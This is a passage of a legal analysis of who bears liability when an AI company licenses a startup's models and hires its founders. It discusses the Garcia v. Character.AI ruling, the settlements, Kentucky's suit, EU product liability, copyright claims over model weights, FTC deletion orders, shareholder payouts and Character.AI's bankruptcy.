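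This looks like the weakest step in her reasoning. Renting out computers is different from helping to fit a model into an app, and the seat maker was arguably more involved in the Saturn's design than a cloud provider is in its customers' software. At trial, Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google's engineers had worked on Character.AI or that the app contained something Google owned.

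Conway also accepted, at this stage, that the model's human-like manner was the defect and had caused Setzer's death. A claimant must still show a defective part or substantial participation, so Goldman goes too far in fearing that anyone who supplies a language model for other companies' apps could now be strictly liable for whatever the apps do. But many models are designed to sound human, and if that counts as a defect, a supplier could be liable without any role in building the app.

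### Knowingly helping

In Florida, aiding and abetting requires that someone else committed a wrong, that the helper actually knew about it, and that the helper gave substantial assistance. Carelessness and ignoring warning signs do not meet the knowledge requirement. Conway cited a ruling against Wells Fargo in which the plaintiff alleged that the bank's own fraud investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. The judges thought this could show that the bank knew of the customer's Ponzi scheme.

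Garcia's equivalent was Google's internal research on LaMDA. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text that no person was accountable for. Conway held that, if Garcia's allegations were true, they could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Google had argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict-liability wrong, because strict liability doesn't require knowledge. Conway rejected this argument. The maker's knowledge may be irrelevant to its own liability, but a claimant can still prove what the helper knew.

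For the third element, Google relied on the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting ISIS use their platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. ISIS had used services open to everyone, and the companies' algorithms had treated its posts like any other content. Conway thought Google's cloud service was different because it was available only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, tailored to Character.AI's needs. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

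The distinction makes sense in principle, but nobody had yet tested the facts behind it. Cloud providers often tailor their services to large customers, which alone does not suggest they know of any wrongdoing. Knowledge is the harder element to prove. Google's doubts about LaMDA in 2021 concerned a different product, and Goldman points out that Google may have believed that it or Character.AI had since dealt with the problem.

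### A ruling on allegations

Conway was deciding motions to dismiss, in which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they state a plausible claim. She did not find that Google had built any part of Character.AI or had known of a defect. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. Google had no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE. The case therefore settled without a higher court reviewing her reasoning.

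After the ruling, a Google spokesman said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The first point does not answer Garcia's claims, because both the component and the aiding-and-abetting claims assume two separate companies. The second point does answer the component claim, if it is true. In October 2026 a spokesman again said that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products, according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

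### What the license added

Setzer downloaded the app on April 14, 2023, and died on February 28, 2024. Character.AI announced its deal with Google more than five months later, on August 2, so the license could not have contributed to his death. Garcia's main claims against Google depended on the earlier relationship.

| What Google allegedly did | When | How the judge used it |
|---|---|---|
| Built LaMDA, and was warned by employees about how users would respond | By 2021 | To support the claim that Google supplied a component, and that it knew of a defect |
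| Provided cloud computing to Character.AI | From May 2023 | To support substantial participation in the product and substantial assistance |
| Licensed Character.AI's models | August 2024 | Not enough for unjust enrichment |
| Rehired the founders | August 2024 | As part of a possible reason for suing the founders in Florida |

The license did matter to Garcia's claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a person recover a benefit that someone else has unfairly kept. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from Setzer's data by getting models trained on it. Conway held that this benefit was too indirect under Florida law. She let the claim continue only because Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the user data itself, and said that discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence, might disprove this. Her reasoning suggests that receiving a startup's models is not enough to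 make a hiring company liable for unjust enrichment to the users whose data trained them.

### A hiring company with no earlier ties

If Google had never employed the founders, invested in Character.AI or sold it computing power, Garcia would have had almost no claim against the company. Google would not have supplied any part of the chatbot and could not have helped with wrongs that it knew nothing about. The component theory also requires Google to have supplied a part to Character.AI, but under the license Character.AI supplied its models to Google. If Google built those models into a product that hurt someone, Character.AI would be the component-part manufacturer. A deal like this can therefore expose the remaining company to claims over the hiring company's products as well as its own.

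If the hiring company keeps helping the startup after the deal, its knowledge should be easier to prove, because the people who know most about the old product's problems now work for the hiring company. The claimant would still need to prove substantial assistance. A single license payment seems unlikely to count because it looks like a purchase. Running the old app on specially adapted servers would be much closer to what Garcia alleged. The Texas families' claim that Google financed 18 months of Character.AI's operations falls in between, because financing keeps a product running without shaping its design.

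A claimant might also argue that the hiring company made the old product more dangerous by taking away the engineers who could have fixed it. This claim would be new and probably weak. Florida law recognizes a duty of care when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others, but only if they can control that risk. A hiring company that has left the app with the startup can argue that it has no such control. Employers are also generally free to hire other companies' staff, and judges would be reluctant to hold them liable for the consequences.

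### The founders

Limited liability does not excuse shareholders from wrongs they commit personally. A founder who designed a dangerous product can in principle be sued alongside the company, even after moving to another employer. The new employer is ordinarily not responsible, because employers are liable for what their staff do in the course of working for them. Google did not become liable for Shazeer's decisions as chief executive of Character.AI by rehiring him, but it could be liable for his earlier work on LaMDA, which he did as a Google employee. Google may have promised to cover the founders' legal costs or damages, as companies sometimes do for senior staff, but no such promise is public.

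Much of the dispute about Shazeer and De Freitas was over where Garcia could sue them. A court needs personal jurisdiction over a defendant, which usually requires the defendant to have a sufficient connection with the state. Both men live in California, and Garcia accepted that they had no sufficient connection of their own with Florida. She relied instead on the alter-ego exception, which treats a company's connections as those of its owners. To use it, she had to show that the founders controlled Character.AI so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this injured her.

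Conway found allegations that might support this theory. Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model and had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. Like the Texas families, she alleged that the deal with Google had left the company a shell. Conway refused for the time being to dismiss the founders from the case, gave Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction, and let the founders ask again in 90 days.

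The shell allegation seems unlikely to have mattered much. Character.AI had raised $193 million and had 130 employees before the deal, so it is hard to argue that it had no independent existence. Setzer also died before the deal, so leaving a shell behind could have made it harder for his mother to collect damages but could not have caused his death.

Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that Shazeer had renewed his motion and that her lawyers had opposed it in September 2025 (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Judging by a December 5, 2025 headline on Law360's page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a Character.AI executive then lost a ruling in the case, quite possibly on this motion.

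The same argument arose in Texas. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) quotes Shazeer's objection that the families had alleged no facts connecting him with the state. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025) reports the families' reply that the founders were the company's "alter egos" and had personally financed, designed and coded the product. A win on jurisdiction would not have cleared either founder of responsibility. The families could still have sued them in California if they filed in time, though this would have meant a second lawsuit far from home.

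### The settlements

Court filings on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also agreed to settle four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties still had to finalize the agreements and the courts to approve them, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not made public. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later issued a joint statement about youth safety, but Duffy does not describe Google as joining it.

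Google may have settled without expecting to lose, since companies also settle for other reasons, such as to avoid legal costs or to keep a jury from hearing about a child's death. How much Google paid, if anything, is not public, so it is unclear whether the people harmed relied on Google's money or the startup's.

Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or known about a defect, and Conway never had to decide whether the evidence supported the claims. Other claimants can cite her order, but judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. A claimant suing a different hiring company would also need evidence of links to the product comparable to LaMDA and the cloud contract.

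### Kentucky's suit

Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filings, but he did not sue Google. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) is a civil enforcement action in state court. It accuses the defendants of unfair and deceptive practices and describes the chatbot as defective and unreasonably dangerous. It mentions Google mainly as the founders' former employer and as a licensee of the technology.

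Garcia cites Google's refusal to release LaMDA as evidence of what Google knew, while Coleman uses the same history to show what the founders knew when they left to build something similar. He quotes Shazeer telling an interviewer in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that a startup could move faster. He also alleges that Shazeer was a majority shareholder and that both men personally wrote a substantial part of the model. The founders' own conduct is a firmer basis for personal liability than ownership. Coleman bases Kentucky's jurisdiction over them on their part in designing, marketing or operating the product that Kentucky residents used, as well as on the alter-ego theory.

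The original version had many passages blacked out. On October 7, 2026, Coleman filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz describes. It alleges that one chatbot told a user who felt bad about their appearance to "starve yourself for a week or two" and that another encouraged someone who was thinking of cutting themselves. Kentucky says these chats took place in 2025, though Horwitz notes that their circumstances are unclear.

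The founders had been back at Google for months by 2025. To hold them responsible for chats from that year, Coleman would have to connect the harm to design choices they made before leaving Character.AI. They could answer that the company's new managers had time to change the product. Google could give a similar answer if sued over the same chats, unless it was still helping to run the app.

Five days after Coleman's filing, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Kentucky was among the states that then filed a notice in the bankruptcy court reserving the right to object to a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No court appears to have published a ruling on the substance of Kentucky's claims. The founders now matter more as defendants because a company's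 bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect its co-defendants.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply from December 9, 2026. It settles one of the questions Conway faced by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or through the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The damage can include medically recognized harm to psychological health, which matters for chatbots. But the preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, so European lawyers may still argue about which parts of a chatbot are design and which are content.

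The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable together with the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. This applies only if the component made the product defective and the finished product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A component manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The directive has no direct equivalent of Florida's rule on substantial participation.

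A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Google's cloud service might fit that description. But a claimant would have to show that the service itself was defective, and servers that work properly are not defective. A claim like Garcia's would be stronger with proof that Google had supplied the model.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. If product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. The modifier can avoid liability for defects in parts that its changes did not affect. A hiring company that retrained a licensed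 model and released it under its own name would be a manufacturer even without this rule. The rule matters more for a company that takes over a startup's existing app, changes it and relaunches it.

The directive does not make a company liable merely for licensing technology and hiring the people who built it. It also has no category for knowing helpers, and it leaves fault-based claims to national law. It would not help people in Setzer's position, because it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. If a hiring company licensed a chatbot in 2024 and launched its own version in 2027, the new rules would cover that version, while the startup's original would stay under the 1985 directive unless it had changed substantially.

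## Claims that follow the model: copyright, personal data and court orders

A hiring company can infringe copyright just by using the model it licensed, even if it sells nothing dangerous and inherits none of the startup's debts. If the model contains copies of other people's books, the company copies those books again every time it installs the model on a server, and their authors can sue.

Claims over training, by contrast, stay with the startup that did the copying unless a court treats the licensee as its successor. If a startup downloads thousands of novels to train a model, a company that later licenses the finished model had no part in the copying. Authors could argue that the licensee contributed to the infringement, but a company can't contribute to copying that finished before it got involved. A hiring company that had rented computers to the startup during training would be easier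 to accuse. But the US Supreme Court limited this kind of liability for internet service providers in 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026), and cloud companies will probably rely on that ruling.

US judges have largely rejected some authors' argument that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, like the film of a novel) of everything in its training data, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Under that argument, anyone who copied the model would infringe. The judge in a case against Meta called it "nonsensical". An author suing a licensee therefore has to show that a recognizable part of the book is in the model or comes out of it.

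A hiring company is also responsible for what its own product writes. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. In 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim that the defendants' models had produced text too similar to the newspaper's. The *Times* also accuses Microsoft of helping to train the models, so Microsoft is not a pure example of a licensee.

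### Why the license is no defense

A startup can license only what it owns, which may include its code and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but not a novel that the weights contain. The hiring company's belief that the startup had the rights is no defense, because copyright infringement does not require knowledge or intent.

A company's ignorance of copyright infringement can reduce the damages it owes but does not remove its liability. A US copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim statutory damages without proving loss, usually $750 to $30,000 per work. The amount can rise to $150,000 for willful infringement and fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. A company that has just hired the engineers who collected the training data will find it hard to show this.

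### What US courts had decided by late 2026

Most of the American litigation concerns training, and the main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, William Alsup called the technology "spectacularly" transformative in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, meaning that it put the books to a very new purpose. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria reached the same result but emphasized that the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, so authors with better evidence could still win.

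In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in a case about Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her description of the use as "minimally transformative at best".

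Ross's system returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* describes Ross as defunct and reports that the judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case. If Ross had licensed its search engine to a larger company before it closed, Thomson Reuters would have had to show that the licensee itself had copied headnotes to use this ruling against it. The fair-use question in the main group of cases against OpenAI was still open on November 3, 2026, when CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting OpenAI, published *AI and Copyrights*.

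Fair use for training does not necessarily excuse piracy. Alsup refused to rule for Anthropic on the books it had taken from pirate sites, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in July (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026), and several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The authors give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, but not over the model's outputs or over anything Anthropic does from August 25, 2025. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies derived from them, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. A startup that settled on these terms would be released only for its own past conduct, so the release would not cover a hiring company that ran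 the model a year later.

For a licensee, the most important question is whether a model's weights contain copies, and US courts had not yet faced it when Lemley and Cooper were writing in mid-2026. Their evidence comes from extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce essentially all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Given any 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row from the book, it has a better than 95% chance of producing exactly the next 50. With other books, such as *Sandman Slim*, thousands of attempts extracted nothing significant.

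They tentatively conclude that courts will find a copy in the model only when the work is easy to extract. A book that comes out once in thousands of tries would probably not count. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an earlier article by Cooper and James Grimmelmann, sets a lower threshold. It requires only that the chance of getting a near-exact copy be too high to be a coincidence, which would expose licensees to claims over many more books.

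European judges have also disagreed about whether AI models contain the works they were trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because prompts could make the models reproduce them, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. London's High Court found no evidence that Stability AI's image generator had stored Getty Images' pictures. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed that ruling as under appeal in February.

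On Lemley and Cooper's view, a company that installs Llama 3.1 70B on its servers copies *Harry Potter*, even if no user ever asks for the text. The company could argue that the copy is legally trivial because filters make the text hard to extract, or that keeping it is fair use. The conclusion is more persuasive coming from Lemley, who has represented defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because it is unfavorable to AI companies.

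Judges can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *Times* has asked for that in its case. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons to refuse such orders, but they think it may be impossible to remove a single work completely from a trained model. For a hiring company that has built products on the model, losing it could cost more than the damages.

### Trade secrets and personal data

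A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike in copyright, a licensee's liability for using one depends on what it knew. Under US federal law and the similar laws of most states, the licensee is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly or was breaking a duty of confidence.

Suppose the startup built its model with code stolen from a rival. If the hiring company has no reason to know this, it is not liable for using the model until the rival writes to it about the theft. Any use after that is knowing use, but a judge may let the company keep using the model in return for a royalty if it invested heavily before the letter arrived. The rival's best reply would be that the company knew about the theft from the start, through the engineers it hired.

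In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. If people can extract personal data from a model, a company that runs it for its own purposes is probably a controller in its own right. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said it expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A hiring company can do this more easily than most, since it can ask its new staff. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the developer's earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful. Taking over the startup's stored user chats would be a separate use of personal data and need its own legal basis.

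### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as the data behind them. Everalbum, a photo app company, had used customers' pictures for facial recognition without the consent it had promised to ask for. Its settlement in January 2021 gave it ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). A year later the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed that it had done so. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement over Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app, which included a $1.5 million penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the duty to delete as covering models that the defendants themselves had developed.

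Neither settlement, as these law firms describe it, required a licensee to delete anything. The FTC came closer to doing so in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. But the duty fell on Rite Aid, and a licensee that had paid for lasting rights to a model might well ignore such a request.

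After the Everalbum settlement, the law firm Debevoise (2021) warned that companies that license AI from others also faced a greater risk of losing it. The warning applies most directly to customers who use a model on the startup's servers. A hiring company with its own copy of the weights would still have it after the startup deleted the original. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, lists the effect on unrelated third parties among the limits of deletion orders, so there would also be objections to extending an order to the hiring company's copy. The FTC could bring a separate case against the hiring company, but it would have to show that the hiring company itself had broken the law.

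Some FTC orders cover a company's "successors and assigns". The 2025 court order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc*, a case about dating services, includes them in its definition of the defendants. An assign receives ownership of property or rights, whereas a non-exclusive licensee receives only permission to use them. Whether a company is a successor depends on the tests for inherited liability, under which Google and Microsoft would probably not be liable. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "successors and assigns" cannot extend an order to people whom Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure does not allow a court to bind.

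Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a judge ordered John Staff to stop infringing a patent. His brother Joseph, who had worked for him as a salesman, later infringed it in a business of his own. Judge Learned Hand held that the order did not bind Joseph, because he was acting for himself. Founders who have left a startup for Google are in much the same position.

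A court order against the startup would also bind a hiring company that helped the startup evade it, for example by taking the model after a judge had ordered the startup to delete it and running it for the startup's customers. A company that had licensed the model before the case began, and used it only in its own products, would be much safer. A claimant could cite the labor case *Golden State Bottling*, in which an order bound a buyer that knew about the seller's unfair labor practice, but that buyer had acquired the whole business.

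### A startup that trained on pirated books

Suppose, using invented book counts, that a startup downloads 100,000 pirated books, trains a model on them and licenses the model to a company that hires its whole team. Suppose also that 1,000 of the books are easy to extract from the model, that the authors registered all their books in time, and that a US court adopts the test that Lemley and Cooper expect. If the court holds that the downloads infringed, the startup owes at least $75 million (100,000 × $750). The hiring company's legal position depends on what it does next.

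| What the hiring company does | Copyright | Trade secrets and EU personal data | Deletion order against the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the weights | Liable for copying the 1,000 books unless a defense succeeds, and for any infringing output | Liable for stolen secrets once it has reason to know; probably a controller if users can extract personal data | Binds it only if it has notice and acts in concert with the startup |
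| Retrains from scratch with the team's know-how | No claim from the old model, but a claim like the startup's if it reuses the pirated files | Staff may use their general skills but not stolen secrets; the company is a controller for its own training data | Does not cover the new model if the company used none of the startup's data |
| Never uses the license | None if it never received the weights; storing them on a server could infringe | Little, unless it knowingly acquired stolen secrets or received user data | Nothing to delete, unless it stored the weights |

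The minimum statutory damages for running the weights are $750,000, or 1% of the startup's bill. These damages are set per work, so installing the model on more servers does not increase them. But the total is $30 million at the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per book, and a company that kept running the model after the authors complained could face up to $150 million.

Retraining exposes the hiring company to the least legal liability, because copyright protects the text of a book and not what engineers learned by training on it. The company would have to pay for computing power and lawful data. It should also avoid training the new model on text generated by the old one, which could contain memorized passages. The authors would be left with a $75 million claim against a startup that has lost its team. This may be the usual situation, if Fridman is right that hiring companies mainly want know-how.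 Google may have come close to the last row of the table, since some of its AI staff knew of no plan for Character.AI's technology.

### Promises in the license

A hiring company can ask the startup for a warranty, a promise that something is true, such as that it obtained its training data lawfully. If the promise is false, the hiring company can sue for its loss. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of claims that other people bring. An indemnity is usually more useful for authors' claims, because it can cover legal fees and may apply even if the startup did nothing wrong. But it does not bind the authors, who can still sue the hiring company and collect from it, and the company then has to recover the money from the startup.

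The startup's indemnity is worth only what the startup can pay. Inflection's fee went to its investors, and Poolside's is due to go to its own. If a claim arrives after the startup has paid out the money, the indemnity may be worth little. In a bankruptcy, the hiring company would usually be one of many unsecured creditors.

The promise is worth more if the hiring company still owes part of the fee, as Nvidia did for Groq's license in April 2026. If the contract allows it, the company can subtract its losses from what it owes. It could also put part of the fee in escrow, where a neutral third party holds the money until the likely claims have surfaced. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft, Google or Nvidia negotiated any of these protections. A large company may not bother, especially if it never intends to run the licensed model.

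## Who gets the license fee, and what is left for people harmed

The license fee goes to the startup, so at first anyone with a claim against the startup, including people harmed by its product, can hope to collect from that money. Once the board pays it out to shareholders, injured people can collect only from what the startup kept, unless someone can make the shareholders give some of it back.

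### Where the money went

Press reports in March 2024 said that Inflection's earliest investors would get 1.5 times what they had put in, and later investors 1.1 times. The money supposedly came from Microsoft's $620 million license fee and the $30 million it paid for a waiver of claims over the hiring. Those payments would not have been enough, because investors had put in more than $1.5 billion, and 1.1 times that is about $1.65 billion, roughly two and a half times what Microsoft paid. Inflection may also have returned unspent cash, or the multiples may have counted shares that investors kept. Either way, a user of Pi with a claim could not have expected much of the fee to remain.

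Adept's investors recovered everything they had put in, so that payout also seems to have taken most of the money.

Press reports from August 2024 said that Google's money would buy out Character.AI's shareholders at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Shazeer had made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. Neither company published how much the shareholders received or when. If the reports are right, only a small part of Google's $2.7 billion stayed in the business.

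### Who could bargain

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which give them the right to be paid before founders and staff if someone buys the company. A license may not trigger that right, since nobody has bought the company. But investors often have board seats and a veto over major transactions, so founders would be unwise to leave for Google without their agreement, and a payout is the obvious way to get it.

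Employees the hiring company wants can ask for a good salary and something for their startup shares. Those without an offer have far less bargaining power. When Cognition bought Windsurf, it said all the remaining employees would share financially in the deal, but they were lucky that a buyer appeared within days.

The startup can also bargain, because it may have claims against departing staff who take confidential information and against the company that recruited them. Inflection's waiver covered such claims.

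Users injured by the technology have no part in these negotiations, and some are injured only afterward. The hiring company has little reason to pay them to give up their claims, because those claims are mostly against the startup.

A release is a contract, so it binds only those who agree to it. Inflection could give up its own right to sue Microsoft, but not a Pi user's. Court-approved class settlements are an exception, since they can bind class members who received notice and did not opt out. Bankruptcy is a much narrower exception. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have shielded the Sackler family, who owned the drug maker Purdue, from opioid claimants who had not consented.

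A startup that releases its founders from liability can still hurt injured users indirectly. If the startup has a good claim against its founders for taking too much money, that claim is an asset that could help pay its creditors, including those users. A board that gives the claim up as part of the deal leaves less for them.

### How the fee protects directors

The directors of a Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A founder who sits on the board while negotiating a job at Google has a conflict of interest, because he might accept a lower license fee in return for a better job offer. Shareholders could sue him, but they would have trouble proving a loss if the fee had given them a good price for their shares.

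The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *In re Trados* (2013) shows how much the price matters. Venture investors had strong influence on the board of Trados, a software company, which the board sold for $60 million. Managers and preferred shareholders took all of the money, and ordinary shareholders got nothing. The judge criticized how the directors had reached their decision but ruled for them because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale. Character.AI's directors would have a much easier case because their deal brought in $2.7 billion, and investors had valued the company at $1 billion.

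No lawsuit by investors or left-behind employees over any of the main AI deals appears to have become public, probably largely because of the payouts. An investor who made a profit has little to sue about, and may have signed a release to get it. The Covariant whistleblower complained about the state of that company rather than suing for a share of the money.

Injured users cannot enforce these duties directly. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors have no direct claim against directors for breach of fiduciary duty, even if the company is insolvent. Creditors of an insolvent company can sue on its behalf, but any money they win goes to the company.

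Delaware also limits the payouts themselves. A company can generally pay dividends or buy back its shares only out of surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and a usually tiny amount of stated capital. A large license fee creates plenty of surplus on paper. Directors who carelessly approve an unlawful payout are personally liable for six years afterward, but they have a defense if they relied in good faith on the company's accounts or an expert valuation.

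Delaware company law is much stricter when a company dissolves. Before paying its shareholders, the company must provide for claims it knows about and for unknown claims that, based on the facts it has, are likely to arise within ten years. If it does not, the shareholders may have to repay what they received. This is the only part of Delaware company law that plainly requires a company to provide money for people who have not yet sued, and it does not apply to a startup that stays in existence after losing its team in a license-and-hire deal.

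### A $500 million fee and $120 million of judgments

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a startup receives a $500 million license fee, pays $450 million to its shareholders and keeps $50 million. It has no other assets or debts. Two years later, courts award injured users $120 million.

If the startup has spent nothing in the meantime, the users share $50 million, or about 42 cents on the dollar. If it has lost $2 million a month, it has only $2 million left, and the users get less than 2 cents on the dollar. The table does not account for such losses.

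| Arrangement | What the users collect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| License-and-hire deal | $50 million | The startup pays $50 million; users lose $70 million |
| Merger into the hiring company | $120 million | The hiring company |
| Purchase of all the shares for $500 million | Probably $120 million, because the startup keeps its technology and team | The hiring company, as owner |
| License-and-hire deal with $120 million held in reserve | $120 million | Shareholders, who receive $380 million |
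| License-and-hire deal with $50 million in cash and $100 million of insurance | $120 million if the policy covers the claims | The insurer and the startup |

In the merger or the share purchase, a hiring company that expected the claims would have offered less than $500 million, so the old shareholders would bear some of the cost. A share purchase also protects users less reliably than a merger, because the new owner could let the startup fail or move its staff elsewhere. But if the new owner took the startup's technology without paying for it, creditors could challenge the transfer.

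A reserve moves the $70 million loss from the users to the shareholders, which seems fairer because the shareholders profited from the product and could have asked about its dangers. The right amount is hard to choose. A board that set aside $60 million would leave users with half of what they were owed, while one that set aside $300 million might keep investors waiting years for money that wasn't needed to pay claims.

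Insurance lets a startup replace an unknown loss with a known premium, and it gives the insurer a reason to investigate the product. But insurers do not normally cover claims the buyer already knows about, and since January 2026 they have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The startups that most need cover may therefore be unable to get it. A rule could let companies choose between a reserve and insurance, and release the reserve in stages as the time limits for claims run out.

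### Getting the payout back

The users in the example could also try to recover the missing $70 million from the shareholders under voidable-transfer law. Nearly every US state has a version of it, and the federal Bankruptcy Code has its own.

Creditors have a much better chance of reversing the startup's payout to shareholders than its license to the hiring company. The startup received $500 million for the license, then paid its shareholders $450 million. Lawyers ask whether a debtor got "reasonably equivalent value", meaning about what a fair exchange would bring. At $500 million, the license easily passes. The payout normally fails, because a company that buys back its own shares gains no property that creditors could collect from.

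Creditors must also prove one of two things. They can show that the startup actually intended to put the money out of their reach. Otherwise they have to show that it was in bad enough financial condition, and there are three ways to do that:

- The startup was insolvent, or the payout made it so. Under most state laws, only people who already had claims at the time can rely on this. Someone hurt before the payout counts, even if they had not yet sued.
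- The payout left the startup with unreasonably little capital for its business. Later victims can use this too.
- The startup expected, or should have expected, to run up debts it could not pay. This also protects later victims.

When a court tests solvency, it discounts uncertain claims by their probability. Suppose that on the day of the payout the startup had kept $50 million and faced a 25% chance of owing the $120 million. Its expected liability was $30 million, so it was solvent. At a 50% chance, its expected liability would have been $60 million and it would have been insolvent. The threshold is about 42%. Nobody can estimate such a probability well for a new kind of chatbot, and the directors will call an expert who thought it was low. Creditors may do better by arguing that the startup kept too little capital, since they can use its monthly losses as evidence.

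Creditors would find it harder to recover money from the hiring company because it paid for what it got. They would have to persuade a judge to treat the license and the payout as one transaction, in which the startup gave up valuable technology and kept almost none of the price. Some courts have combined the steps of leveraged buyouts in this way. In *United States v. Tabor Court Realty* (1986), the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against a lender that knew its loan would pass through the borrowing companies to their shareholders. Google presumably knew that much of its money would go to Character.AI's shareholders, which would support part of the creditors' case. But the startup must also have been in financial trouble, and Character.AI kept the technology it licensed, so it is unclear how much a court would make Google return.

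### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets managers keep running a company while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets and would close the app if no suitable buyer appeared.

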